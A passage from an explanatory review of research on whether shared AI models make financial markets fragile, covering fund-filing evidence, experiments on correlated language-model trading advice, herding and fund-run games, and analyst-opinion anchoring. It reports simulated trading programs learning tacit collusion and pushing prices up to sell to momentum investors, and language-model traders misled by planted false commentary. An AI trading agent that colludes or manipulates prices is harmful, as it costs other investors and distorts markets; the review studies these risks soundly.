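The combined portfolio weights each manager by size, so the largest ones dominate it. Suppose that ten equally large managers each keep 10 per cent of their money in Nvidia and 90 per cent in one smaller company, a different one for each manager. The combined portfolio then holds 10 per cent in Nvidia and 9 per cent in each smaller company, and the similarity between any two managers, measured against this portfolio, is −0.11. If a very large index fund joins and the combined portfolio becomes 40 per cent Nvidia and 6 per cent each of the others, the similarity rises to 0.02. The ten managers have not traded, but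 each now appears to be betting heavily against Nvidia. The similarity stays at −0.11 when it is measured against the average manager, because the index fund then counts as only one of eleven.

The percentages also overstate the change because average similarity started near zero. It rose 227.7 per cent, from about 0.008 to about 0.026, so the managers' bets were still almost unrelated. In Meng and Chen's sample of managers with more than $500 million, which firms could enter and leave, changing the benchmark turned the increase into a decrease.

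Much of the rest of the increase comes from a few companies. The similarity between managers' whole portfolios and the combined portfolio rose by 30.5 per cent, but by only 7.7 per cent after Meng and Chen removed the ten largest shares. Among the half of managers who stray furthest from the index, active positions outside the top ten became no more alike. Axios' *AI is making hedge funds unable to hedge* (2025) reports a 12-month correlation of 0.955 between hedge fund returns and the S&P 500, close to the highest on record, and attributes this to the dominance of a few AI shares.

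If a language model steered everyone towards Nvidia, the effect would appear among the largest shares, so excluding them would hide it. Growing index funds and rising prices would have the same effect, however, and the filings do not distinguish between the three causes. In the four quarters to June 2026, active positions became slightly more alike even outside the top ten, but four quarters are too few to tell whether this is a trend.

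Larger figures for the effect of AI on portfolios come from models. An April 2026 version of Meng and Chen's paper used a theory of AI adoption to estimate that AI could make extreme losses 18 to 54 per cent larger. It inferred the share of institutions using AI partly from how alike their portfolios had become, so it assumed much of the link between AI use and similar portfolios that it needed to prove. The December version drops that estimate and describes what remains of the model as uncalibrated. *AI-Driven Alpha Decay* (2026) reports that portfolio similarity rose by 58 per cent among institutions using AI and by 19 per cent among others. The section heading refers to 13F evidence, but the portfolios are simulated, and the simulation assumes that AI tools give their users correlated signals.

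### Other ways of sorting funds

Hedge funds that use AI also seem to have less correlated returns than other hedge funds. Chen, Sialm and Xu (2026), in *The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management*, classified American hedge funds using the funds' descriptions of their own strategies. The average correlation between two AI funds' returns was 0.021, compared with 0.124 between two other funds of the same type, according to NBER's *Artificial Intelligence and Hedge Fund Investing* (2026). By the earlier formula, the combined return of 100 AI funds is then as variable as that of about 32 independent funds, while the combined return of 100 other funds is as variable as that of about 7.5.

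The abstract of the August 2025 version reported the opposite, that AI funds moved together more than others. The AI funds are few, with about $12 billion in 2024, and most trade easily sold assets in many markets rather than picking shares. They may differ from one another because the early users of a technology are specialists who build their own models. If so, the finding provides little evidence about firms that rent the same model.

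Leung and colleagues, by contrast, found that share funds around the world that used AI followed one another's holdings more closely than those that did not. They matched 2,698 funds that used AI with 2,374 similar ones that did not and tracked their holdings each month from January 2022 to June 2024. When the other AI funds together increased their holding of an asset by 1 per cent, an AI fund typically increased its own by 0.18 per cent, compared with 0.14 per cent for the group that did not use AI. Part of the difference may come from funds run by the same company, which the comparison does not exclude.

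The agreement depended on what the funds used AI for. Funds that used it to predict asset values traded in step with one another, as did funds that used it to gauge the market's mood, but each group traded slightly against AI funds outside it. In the most volatile months, the funds predicting asset values increased their holdings of shares and other risky assets by about 2 per cent, while the funds gauging the market's mood cut theirs by about 10 per cent. These opposing trades weaken the fourth link, price pressure. Most of those months were in 2022, when interest rates were rising, so the study did not test a sudden crash.

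There is less evidence on the older question of whether quantitative funds trade more alike than human-run ones. Simona Abis compared American share funds of both kinds from 2000 to 2017 and found that the quantitative ones did better outside recessions and worse during them, according to the CFA Institute. Funds that fall behind at the same time may share a weakness, but average returns do not show how alike their trades were. AQR, itself a quantitative manager, reports in Institutional Investor's *What Quant and Discretionary Strategies Have in Common* that correlations are as low among quantitative investors as among human stock pickers. AQR has an interest in that finding, and August 2007 showed that funds with low average correlations can still exit their positions together.

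### Synchrony under strain

Sabkha and Jbir, in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Herding and Systemic Fragility in Financial Markets*, measured AI use from the text of large American financial firms' annual reports and tracked those firms' own share prices daily from 2010 to 2025. Higher AI use across the sector went with lower systemic stress in ordinary times, and AI use did not increase herding on average. But in falling markets, higher sector-wide use went with stronger herding, especially after 2017.

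Herding here means that the firms' share price changes differ less than expected on a given day. Suppose that one bank's shares usually move half as much as the market and another's one and a half times as much. When the market falls by 2 per cent, they should fall by 1 and 3 per cent, a gap of 2 points. When it falls by 6 per cent, the gap should widen to 6 points. If it is only 4 points, this counts as herding.

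That is indirect evidence about recommendation engines, because the test covers investors' purchases of bank shares, not the banks' own share purchases. Investors would produce the same result if they all sold shares in every financial company after the same bad news, which Bikhchandani and Sharma call spurious herding. AI use across the sector has also grown over time, so its effect is hard to separate from those of other changes after 2017. By contrast, Meng and Chen found that managers' portfolios were not detectably more alike in quarters when expected market volatility was high.

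### What a null result can rule out

The return data are evidence against the simplest version of the concern, that American funds whose advisers disclose AI already move together much more than other funds. They are much weaker evidence against a small effect, because imperfect labels shrink any difference between the groups. Suppose that two funds behave more alike only if both use AI, and that 83 per cent of advisers labelled "yes" and 55 per cent of those labelled "no" really use it. The second figure is the share of asset managers in Mercer's survey that had built AI into an investment process. Under these assumptions, both funds would use AI in 69 per cent of the "yes" pairs and 30 per cent of the "no" pairs, so the comparison would show only 39 per cent of the true difference.

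The labels also don't identify which model a firm uses. If clients of one provider all buy a share while clients of another sell it, the AI group as a whole can look no more alike than the rest. The funds in Leung and colleagues' study partly offset one another in this way.

Infrequent reporting can also hide brief losses, such as those of August 2007. A filing at the end of that September would have shown only the cuts in positions that funds had not yet reversed, and a single return for August would have hidden most of the swing. Meng and Chen conclude that public filings can neither establish nor rule out fragility from shared models, and that supervisors would need to know which model each firm used, when it began using it and for which decisions.

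## An experiment in which better language models gave more similar advice

Fund filings rarely reveal which language model a firm uses, but in an experiment researchers can choose the models and give them all the same information. Jillian Ross, Andrew Lo and three colleagues did this for *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*. They first compared the trades that seven models proposed in identical situations, to test the second link, similar advice. They then let copies of a model trade in a simulated market, to test the fourth link, price pressure.

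### Splitting a trade into two parts

Suppose that a share trades at $100 and its fundamental value is $120. A model that knows both figures should buy. Ross and colleagues wanted to separate the buying that this gap explains from the rest of the trade, so they wrote each trade as

trade = λ × (value − price) + leftover

Here λ is the number of shares a particular model typically buys for each dollar that value exceeds price. If λ is 1.25, the $20 gap accounts for a purchase of 25 shares. The leftover is 5 if the model buys 30 shares and −7 if it buys 18.

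The first part of the trade moves the price towards fundamental value. The leftover is not necessarily a mistake, because it may come from a recent rise in the price, an analyst's opinion, a shortage of cash or a tendency learned in training. If the leftovers are correlated, they do not fully cancel out however many models trade, just as the correlated orders of the hundred funds did not.

The team wrote 64 scenarios that varied the gap, the recent price trend, volatility and analysts' views. Each of the seven models answered every scenario five times, and the team averaged the five answers. They then removed the part of these averages that the gap explained and measured how closely the remainders moved together for each of the 21 pairs of models.

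The researchers rated the models' general ability with MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects, and Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Neither measures skill at trading. On both ratings, pairs of more capable models had more correlated leftovers. Capability and a shared maker together explained 58 per cent of the differences between pairs with MMLU-Pro scores and 47.5 per cent with Chatbot Arena scores. A shared maker had no detectable effect by itself.

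A single model's residuals had a variance of 0.021. Averaging many models can't reduce this below 0.010, which implies an average correlation of about 0.48 between models. With eight of these models, the variance would be 0.011, compared with 0.003 for eight independent models. Averaging even an unlimited number of these models would reduce the variance only about as much as averaging two independent ones.

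The team checked this floor by repeatedly drawing groups of two to eight from their models, and the results followed the formula closely. The check confirms the arithmetic but cannot show that other models would have the same floor, because every draw came from the same seven models.

### Seven models are not 21 independent cases

The pairs of models are not independent, so they provide less evidence of a link between capability and agreement than the same number of independent data points would. Each model belongs to six pairs, so one unusual model affects all six. As a rough guide, if there were only seven independent data points, a relationship as strong as the one for Chatbot Arena would not be statistically significant, and one as strong as that for MMLU-Pro would be barely significant.

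A single weak model could account for much of the link between capability and similar advice. Ross and colleagues write that they tested seven models, but their appendix lists eight without identifying the extra one. The smallest, Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, has a Chatbot Arena score of 1118, while the others range from 1276 to 1467. If it was among the seven, the six pairs that include it were also the six least capable. If its trades were erratic, those pairs would have low correlations, and capability would appear to matter even if the other six models' trades were all equally correlated with one another.

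Erratic trading also lowers the correlation without lowering the floor. Suppose all models share the same leftover, with a variance of 0.010, and each adds its own random noise. If the noise has a variance of 0.020 in weak models and 0.005 in strong ones, two weak models have a correlation of 0.010/0.030, or 0.33, and two strong ones have 0.010/0.015, or 0.67. The correlation is twice as high between strong models, but averaging many models leaves the same variance of 0.010 in both groups, so replacing weak models with strong ones would not make the market riskier. Ross and colleagues recognise that greater capability may shrink the leftovers while making them more correlated, but they report only one floor for all the models, so their results don't show whether the floor rises with capability.

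Some of the agreement may also be sensible. The team removed only the effect of the gap, so if two good models both bought slightly more because analysts were optimistic, the remaining variation in their decisions would be correlated even though neither had made an error.

The finding about makers is even weaker, because only three of the 21 pairs of models had the same maker. The eight listed models are two each from Meta, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, so three same-maker pairs remain whichever one the team omitted.

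### A market full of copies

The simulated market had one asset and ran for 100 rounds. The asset's value started at 100, jumped to 120 in round 33 and fell to 90 in round 66. Language-model traders shared the market with noise traders, who bought and sold at random, and a market maker. In each round the model traders saw the current price, recent prices, their own cash and holdings, and a slightly inaccurate estimate of the asset's value. After they had traded, the price changed by

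price change = δ × (shares bought − shares sold) / number of traders

where a larger δ means a thinner market.

Ross and colleagues ran each version five times, and each run used copies of a single model. With every model, the price stayed closer to value as copies replaced more of the noise traders. The table shows the results when every trader was a copy of the same model.

| Model | MMLU-Pro score | Shares bought per dollar of gap (λ) | Average pricing error |
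|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 72.4% | 1.51 | 1.33 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.0% | 1.25 | 1.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88.0% | 1.15 | 2.10 |

The most capable model left the largest error because it made smaller trades. Suppose δ is 0.2 and the price is 20 below value. Copies of Gemini buy about 30 shares each, which raises the price by 6 and closes 30 per cent of the gap. Copies of Sonnet buy 23 each and close 23 per cent. At these rates, the gap after five rounds is 3.3 in Gemini's market and 5.4 in Sonnet's.

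Large trades help only if the market is deep enough. By the same formula, with a δ of 1.5 and a true value of 120, Gemini's copies would push the price from 100 to 145, then sell and drive it down to 88. Each swing would be larger than the last until they ran out of cash or shares. Traders who all know the true value can therefore destabilise a thin market by acting on it at the same time.

These traders unsurprisingly did better than random ones, since each had an estimate of the asset's value. A short program that bought below the estimate and sold above it would also have improved the price. Comparing them with equally well-informed traders that were not language models would have been more informative.

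The simulation also leaves a gap in the argument that better models can make markets riskier. No market contained a mixture of models, so the team never compared a market whose models agreed closely with one whose models agreed less. They also varied the proportion of model traders but not the total number of traders, so the prediction that correlated leftovers persist as the population grows remains untested.

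### When the shared information was false

In a further test, each trader also read eight pieces of market commentary in every round. In some markets the commentary was a neutral mix, with remarks that analysts were concerned, for example, or that the company had beaten earnings forecasts. In the others, all eight pieces claimed that the estimate of value was 25 to 30 per cent too high and told the traders to use a lower one. The team ran each version three times, with copies of Haiku, Sonnet or Gemini 2.0 Flash.

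With neutral commentary, the model traders still kept the price closer to value than noise traders did, and all their orders moved it towards value. With false commentary, pricing errors grew as the share of model traders rose. When model traders made up the whole market, errors reached five to seven times the baseline, worse than in a market of random traders. Only 68 per cent of Gemini's orders, 54 per cent of Haiku's and 42 per cent of Sonnet's moved the price towards value.

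When the asset's value jumped from 100 to 120, a trader who believed the new estimate was 25 per cent too high would have valued the asset at 96. She would have sold at 100, although the asset was worth 120.

The "five to seven times" figure is hard to reconcile with this set-up. If the price started at 100, noise traders, who know nothing about value, should have left an average error of at least 10, since value was 20 higher for a third of the rounds and 10 lower for another third. Five times that is 50, but traders who fully believed the commentary would have valued the asset at most 36 below its true value, and would have bought if the price had fallen further. The baseline may therefore have been a smaller error, such as the one with neutral commentary, but the direction of the result does not depend on this.

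The design also favoured a large effect. The commentary was unanimous, was repeated in every round, and included an instruction to trade on the wrong figure. The traders had no company accounts to check it against, and a careful person in the same position might well have believed it too. Real news is rarely so uniform, so the result is a worst case rather than a forecast.

The comparison is still useful because the models and trading rules stayed the same and only the commentary changed. Similar advice moved the price towards value when the shared information was accurate and away from it when the information was false, as on the two Nvidia mornings described earlier. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, found similar sensitivity in another simulated market, where a single false headline crashed the price in every run with 400 language-model traders.

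Using models from several makers offers limited protection against this. In an appendix, Ross and colleagues divide the leftover into a part common to one maker's models, a part common to all traders because they face the same conditions, and a part unique to each trader. If these parts have variances of 0.004, 0.006 and 0.011, the correlation is 0.48 between two models from the same maker and 0.29 between two from different makers. Adding more makers averages away the first part but not the second. In the simulated market, most of the second part arose because the traders started with identical cash and holdings and so reached their limits at about the same time. Real funds with similar risk limits could have the same problem.

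### Shared errors on other tasks

Larger studies outside finance support the finding that capable models agree more. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. In one of their datasets, 71 models answered 14,042 questions, each with one right answer and three wrong ones. Two models picking wrong answers at random would match a third of the time, but the actual figure was 60 per cent. The researchers estimate that two models from different companies match about 74 per cent of the time if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average, and 52 per cent if both are one standard deviation less accurate.

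Kim and colleagues also found that sharing a maker increases agreement between models, by about 2 percentage points in this dataset and 7 points in a larger one covering 349 models. Ross and colleagues found no such effect, but three pairs could hardly reveal one of that size, so their result is weak evidence against it. Models from different makers can also make nearly identical errors. One model from Google and another from the software company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced a connection.

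Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, so good models may agree because they choose the same nearly correct answer. Greater accuracy can also outweigh the harm from agreement. In their simulated job market, firms hired the best applicants when they used the latest models from several companies, even though those models agreed more than randomly chosen ones. Firms using language models did worst when they all relied on one randomly chosen model.

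Newer models still make correlated errors. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, compared 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On a mixture of tests, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.53 for models from the same maker and 0.46 for models from different makers. On a harder test, the correlations were 0.40 and 0.38, respectively.

Chen's more important point for financial markets is that correlations between pairs of models do not show how often all the models fail together. Suppose three models each answer four questions. Model A is wrong on questions 1 and 2, and model B on 1 and 3. If model C is wrong on 1 and 4, all three fail on question 1. If C is instead wrong on 2 and 3, they never all fail together. In both cases, each model is wrong half the time and the errors of every pair are uncorrelated.

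Chen then tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems. All of them failed the same 17, about 2.5 times as many as the pairwise correlations implied. Seventeen problems are too few to measure this ratio precisely, so Chen gives a range of 1.7 to 3.4. If the same pattern holds in trading, the correlations that Ross and colleagues measured may understate how often almost every engine is wrong on the same day.

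Guneet Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that using more models adds little independent judgement. Kohli asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences were related, such as whether one contradicted the other. Their votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, compared with 5.8 for human raters. The majority vote was right 72.0 per cent of the time, compared with 71.8 per cent for the best single model.

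### Share price predictions and live advice

Studies that ask models directly about shares find even closer agreement, but their methods exaggerate it. McClellan (2025), in *AI and Financial Fragility*, asked eight models from the United States, Canada, France and China to predict the prices of nine shares and two index investments between one day and one year ahead. The models received a previous price and four economic indicators, including inflation and unemployment. The median correlation was positive for every pair of models, and five of the eight had median correlations close to 1. Those five also scored higher on a mathematics test than the models that agreed less, which fits the link between capability and agreement.

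McClellan did not measure whether the predictions were right, so the agreement may reflect shared knowledge rather than shared error. The prediction dates had already passed, so some models may have reproduced the actual prices from their training data. Each correlation for a given share and time frame was calculated from only five predictions.

The correlations may also be misleading if the predicted values in McClellan's formula were prices rather than percentage changes, because even opposite forecasts could then appear to agree. Suppose that the previous prices are $100, $105, $98, $110 and $115, and that one model always predicts a rise of $1 while another always predicts a fall of $1. Their predicted prices have a correlation of exactly 1, although a client following the first model would always buy and a client following the second would always sell.

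Zhang's record of live advice, in which Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek nearly always agreed on buying, avoids both problems. The three models' errors had a correlation of 0.96, so together they were equivalent to 1.03 independent advisers. The high correlation follows almost automatically, because models that all recommend buying are right or wrong together. Their majority recommendation was right 59.9 per cent of the time, whereas the majority of three independent models with the same accuracy would have been right 64.9 per cent of the time.

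But all three models recommended buying or selling in only 161, or 4.7 per cent, of the 3,398 combinations of share and date for which Zhang could classify the market and measure the later return. In the rest, at least one model advised holding the share or gave no recommendation. The models also differed in how often they recommended selling, which made up 1.8 per cent of Claude's calls, 8.5 per cent of Gemini's and 27.5 per cent of DeepSeek's. Zhang chose the 24 shares, mostly in technology companies, so the models' bullishness may not extend to the rest of the market.

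If models share a tendency to recommend buying, they could crowd more investors into the same shares while prices rise. When prices fall, the same investors would buy what others are forced to sell. Even after the market had fallen over the previous month, the three models all recommended buying in 95.6 per cent of the cases where all of them gave an opinion. Claude still mostly recommended buying during the sell-off of October and November 2026, when the Nasdaq-100 index fell by 19.7 per cent in about six weeks. Such buying could shorten a fall caused by forced selling. But if the fall reflected real bad news, it would increase the buyers' losses, and those who had borrowed could be forced to sell too.

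Zhang recorded what the models recommended, but not what other investors did with similar advice. Ren and colleagues found no study that applied H, the standard measure of herding, to live trading by language-model programs, and none that recorded coordination between firms in a live market. It is therefore unknown how much of the agreement in advice reaches firms' portfolios.

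## Experiments in which language models herded less or traded differently

Ross and colleagues found that more capable language models give more similar advice when they see the same facts. Other experiments gave each trader private information, let it decide whether to trade, or replaced language models with programs that learn by trial and error. Their results cast some doubt on the fear that AI traders will all buy and sell together.

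### A herding game for professionals and language models

Hansen and Lee, who both work in the Federal Reserve system, repeated a laboratory game with language models in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2026). The economists Cipriani and Guarino had originally run the game with 32 professionals from London financial firms.

In the game, an asset is worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability. Eight traders take turns, in random order, to buy one unit, sell one unit or do nothing. Each trader receives a private signal on her turn. A white signal suggests 100 and a blue one suggests 0, and each is right 70 per cent of the time. Everybody sees the earlier trades but not the other traders' signals.

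Before each turn, all the traders state what they would do with a white signal and with a blue one. A trader who would buy in both cases is ignoring her signal. She is herding if most earlier trades were purchases and trading against the crowd if most were sales.

A computerised market maker sets the price, which starts at 50. In the fast-price version of the game, it sets prices on the basis that every trader has a signal, so each trade moves the price a long way and ignoring one's signal is never profitable. In the slow-price version, it sets prices as if there is probably no news about the asset and most trades are random. A trader with a signal knows that there is news and that 95 per cent of the earlier trades came from people with signals. She can learn more from those trades than the price reflects, so copying them can be profitable.

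Suppose four traders have bought, one has sold and one has done nothing. In the slow-price version, each purchase multiplies the market maker's odds that the asset is worth 100 by 1.17, and each sale divides them by 1.17, which puts the price at 62. The next trader multiplies or divides her own odds by 2.26 instead, so she puts the chance that the asset is worth 100 at 92 per cent. A blue signal lowers this only to 83 per cent, so she should buy at 62 whatever her signal.

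The table shows how often the professionals and the models made each kind of decision. The model figures are averages over Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Nova Pro. Newer models have since overtaken all four.

| Share of decisions (%) | Professionals, fast price | Models, fast price | Professionals, slow price | Models, slow price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed either signal | 45.7 | 61.0 | 50.9 | 97.4 |
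| Followed one signal, no trade on the other | 19.6 | 29.5 | 20.1 | 2.6 |
| Herded | 4.9 | 0 | 6.2 | 0 |
| Traded against the crowd | 8.9 | 9.4 | 2.4 | 0 |
| Same trade on both signals, no majority to follow | 5.2 | 0 | 3.4 | 0 |
| No trade on either signal | 12.3 | 0.1 | 16.5 | 0 |
| Traded against both signals | 3.4 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

The models never herded, and the professionals did so in only about one decision in twenty. Hansen and Lee estimated the professionals' rate by simulation because the original study did not report herding in this form. The two groups differed more in the slow-price version, where the models nearly always followed their own signals and the professionals did so about half the time.

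In the slow-price version, herding would have been more profitable than following the signal in about 37 per cent of the models' decisions. In the example above, taken from one of the sessions, Claude 3.7 valued the asset at 70 with a white signal and 30 with a blue one, as if the six earlier trades had not happened. With a blue signal, the asset was worth 83 on average, but Claude would have sold it for 62. Hansen and Lee call such decisions rational, meaning only that the trader acted on its signal.

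The same habit explains why some models traded against the crowd when the price moved fast. In one session, the price had fallen to 15.52 after four sales and one purchase. A model would have bought even with a blue signal, because 30 was more than 15.52. When Hansen and Lee fixed the price at 50, which recreates the conditions of a classic cascade, the models still followed their signals more than 99 per cent of the time.

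### When instructions made the models herd

Hansen and Lee told the models to act as professional traders trained to maximise their firms' profits, but the results barely changed. When they raised the stakes to a million pounds for each unit of the game's currency, the models still herded in only 0.4 per cent of decisions.

When the prompt included an explicit note that copying the crowd was the best choice at that moment, the models herded in 47 per cent of their decisions in the slow-price version, and their average expected profit rose from 3.8 units to 15.0. Nova Pro still never herded, while Claude 3.5 and Llama did so 75 per cent of the time.

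No real trader could receive such a note, because it depends on knowing the exact probabilities behind the game. The note also seems to have appeared too often. For three of the four models, the paper counts herding as the best choice in 87.5 per cent of decisions, or every round but the first. By the paper's own equations, however, herding is not the best choice after only one earlier purchase, because the price is then 54 and a trader with a blue signal values the asset at 49 and should sell. The experiment therefore shows that most of these models will act on an explicit instruction to herd, but it provides much less evidence about whether a firm could train a model to recognise when herding is profitable.

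Profitable herding can also leave prices far from an asset's value. Hansen and Lee simulated 100 rounds of trading by models that received the note. In three quarters of the runs, the final price was within 0.13 of the asset's value. In the worst run it was 99.99 away, because a herd had started from wrong signals and never stopped.

The main limit on this reassuring result is that it concerns herding, while the worry about shared recommendation algorithms is correlated trading. In the game, any two traders had a 42 per cent chance of receiving different signals. If all eight had received the same signal, models that always follow their signals would all have made the same trade, and that trade would have been wrong 30 per cent of the time. Hansen and Lee acknowledge that signals may become more alike if firms use AI to decide whether news is good or bad.

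When an experiment used red for good news and green for bad news, Claude 3.5 bought on bad news and sold on good news in every decision. Claude 3.7 was largely unaffected. Everyone who relied on Claude 3.5 would have made the same error at the same moment without copying anyone, and each would have thought she was acting on her own information.

### When the prompt contains an analyst's opinion

Language models look much more like followers in *Fin-Bias* (Hu and Zhao, 2026). Hu and Zhao collected 8,868 stock analysts' reports, each opening with a bullish, neutral or bearish rating, and asked 19 models to read them and give their own ratings. Each model saw the reports as written, without the opening sentence, and with a false rating in that sentence.

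GPT-5 gave the same rating as the analyst 94.6 per cent of the time when the report included the analyst's real rating. That figure overstates the rating's influence, because the rest of the report supports the same conclusion. Without the report's opening sentence, GPT-5 still matched the analyst 87.4 per cent of the time. Across the 19 models, showing the rating raised agreement by 6 to 21 percentage points.

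The false ratings are a better test because the rest of the report contradicted them. The models repeated the false rating in about 38 per cent of cases on average, though the range was wide.

| Model | Matched the analyst, rating removed | Most that could match a false rating without seeing it | Matched the false rating when shown it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 87.6% | 12.4% | 11.5% |
| GPT-5 | 87.4% | 12.6% | 33.5% |
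| GPT-4 | 89.5% | 10.5% | 48.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 78.8% | 21.2% | 60.4% |

The middle column follows from the first, since a rating that matches the analyst's cannot also match a false one. One sentence at the top of a report of about 4,000 tokens (roughly 3,000 words) therefore changed at least a fifth of GPT-5's ratings and nearly two fifths of Mistral's. Gemma's figures show no sign that it copied.

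Hu and Zhao classed shares by their later returns as bullish (30 per cent), bearish (30 per cent) or neutral (40 per cent). The analysts' opinions were hardly worth copying, since they were right 33 per cent of the time, against 40 per cent for always answering "neutral". Removing every sentence with strongly opinionated words improved most models' accuracy, and some models then did better than the analysts.

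The two experiments can both be right because they presented other people's views in different forms. In the trading game, a model saw a list of other traders' trades and had to work out what those traders probably knew. Its own signal was easier to use because it came with a stated accuracy of 70 per cent. In *Fin-Bias*, the opinion was stated in a plain sentence, and no calculation could give the right rating. A model that relies on the most explicit information in its prompt would follow its own signal in the game and the analyst in the report. It would also herd if instructed to in a note. Neither paper tested this explanation, and Hu and Zhao had no human comparison group, so their results don't show whether people would have copied the false ratings more or less often.

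If the explanation is right, language models may be less likely than people to chase a rising price, but more likely to agree when the same analyst's report reaches many firms. TwinMarket, a simulated market described by Ren and colleagues, fits this. Optimistic views spread among up to 1,000 language-model investors until they produced price bubbles.

### Withdrawing money from a fund

Both of those experiments dealt with buying and selling one share. *Ex Machina* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) studied the fifth link, forced selling, through a game in which investors decide whether to withdraw their money from a mutual fund.

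Suppose 100 investors have $1 each in a fund and 40 of them can leave early. The fund's assets will grow by 10 per cent if it keeps them, but to raise $1 quickly it must sell assets worth $1.25. If nobody leaves, everyone ends up with $1.10. If all 40 leave, the fund must sell assets worth $50 to pay them $1 each. The remaining $50 grows to $55, and the 60 who stayed get about $0.92 each. Each of the 40 therefore does better by doing what the others do.

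When the fund's prospects are very poor, each investor should leave regardless of what the others do, and when they are very good, each should stay. In between, it is best to leave if the others leave and stay if they stay. Economists call this a coordination game, and a bank run is the best-known example.

Anand and colleagues had two kinds of program play the game. One kind used Q-learning, a method of learning by trial and error. A Q-learning program keeps a table with an estimate of what each action is worth in each situation, and after every attempt it updates the estimate:

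new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward − old estimate)

Here α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much weight a new experience gets. The program usually takes the action with the highest estimate but sometimes tries another, which it does less often over time. It receives no theory of the game. The other kind of player was a language model, which received a description of the game and reasoned about what to do.

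When there was no risk of default, the Q-learning programs coordinated almost perfectly, all leaving funds whose prospects were below a certain level and staying in the rest. When staying carried a chance of losing everything, they all withdrew even from funds with strong prospects, although the average return from staying was unchanged.

The reason is that a bad experience can stop a program from collecting further evidence. Suppose that leaving always pays $1, while staying pays $2.40 half the time and nothing the other half, or $1.20 on average. A program with α = 0.25 starts with the correct estimate of $1.20 for staying. One default lowers the estimate to $0.90, so leaving now looks better. The program then rarely stays, so it rarely discovers that its estimate is too low. Psychologists call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that sits on a hot stove once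 will avoid cold ones too. Programs that learn this way can all end up withdrawing without copying one another.

The language models never withdrew from funds with strong prospects. They multiplied payoffs by probabilities, so the risk of default did not change their decisions. When a fund's prospects were middling, some withdrew and some stayed, even though they were identical models with identical instructions. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), the researchers' summary for the European Central Bank, traces this split to their written reasoning, where some copies expected the others to leave and some expected them to stay. The manager of such a fund could know that every investor used the same model and still not know how many were about to withdraw.

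When each language model received a slightly inaccurate private estimate of the fund's prospects, their expectations converged, and they left or stayed together around the level that theory predicts. This happened because each could now use its own estimate to guess what the others had seen. In the herding game, by contrast, private information kept the traders from acting alike.

In this game, the Q-learning programs agreed more than the language models and did more harm, but the harm came from emptying sound funds rather than from agreement itself. One answer in a question-and-answer article from Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025) calls language models the safer of the two for financial stability, though less predictable. That comparison comes from a game with one decision and stated rules. A real run on a fund also involves news, rumours and other investors' visible withdrawals, and *Fin-Bias*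 suggests that what a prompt says about them could matter a good deal.

### Programs that learn to trade together

Programs can also learn to coordinate for profit through trial and error. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated a market in which several Q-learning programs received information about an asset's value and traded on it. The programs could not communicate and had no instructions to cooperate.

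Suppose two trading programs have information that a share trading at $100 is worth $110, and the price rises by $1 for every 1,000 shares they buy between them. If each maximises its own profit given what the other does, each buys about 3,300 shares, the price reaches $106.67, and each earns about $11,100. If both buy only 2,500, the price reaches $105 and each earns $12,500. But either could then earn about $14,100 by secretly buying 3,750. People usually need an agreement, and a way to punish anyone who breaks it, to keep their purchases down.

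The programs often learned to hold back anyway, and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, describes two mechanisms. When there was little random trading, the programs learned that a price beyond a certain threshold led to a period of aggressive trading by the others, so cheating was unprofitable. When there was a lot, they gave up aggressive strategies after a few unlucky losses, much as the investors in the fund game gave up on staying. Goldstein calls the second mechanism "artificial stupidity". With a moderate amount of random trading, neither mechanism appeared and the programs competed.

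Either way, the price ended up further from fundamental value, as in the example, where it stops at $105 instead of $106.67. Market liquidity also fell. A follow-up study, *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026), let the programs plan several steps ahead and added investors who buy whatever has been rising. When there were enough of those investors, the programs learned to push the price up together, let the investors follow, and sell to them at the top. This directly threatens the fourth link, price pressure, because the programs create the price swing instead of amplifying an existing one.

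In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, Aaron Brown (2025) objects to the word "collusion" because it means a secret agreement, and the researchers say there was no agreement, communication or intent. The objection matters for the law, since regulators normally look for evidence of an agreement, but it matters less for prices, which are equally inaccurate whatever the behaviour is called.

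It is unclear whether the programs would behave this way outside a simulation. Goldstein considers the results credible for real markets because a program, unlike a human volunteer, does not know that it is in an experiment. But the programs' results depended on the amount of random trading around them, and in a real market both that amount and the competitors change from day to day. A program that learned to hold back its trading in one market might compete in another. The programs did not need a common supplier to behave this way, so a rule requiring firms to use different suppliers would not prevent it.

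### The same models, a different set of orders

Language models can decline to trade, which weakens the connection between the models firms use and the orders that reach the market. Li and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow*, ran simulated markets with 15 trading agents, five each from the Mistral, Qwen and Llama families of language models. Each agent had cash, up to five shares and an investment goal such as steady income. They kept the agents the same and changed only the wording of a company announcement.

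In one announcement, an invented company laid off 20 per cent of its staff. In the factual version, operating costs would fall by a quarter and the company's cash would last longer, but it would lose one of its three development teams, and sales growth had missed its targets for two quarters. The explanatory version added interpretation and described how some traders had reacted. Across 30 matched pairs of markets, each family had 150 chances to trade in the round when the news arrived.

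| Model family | Factual: purchases | Factual: sales | Explanatory: purchases | Explanatory: sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 21 | 0 | 112 | 0 |
| Qwen | 5 | 67 | 9 | 51 |
| Llama | 7 | 20 | 4 | 19 |
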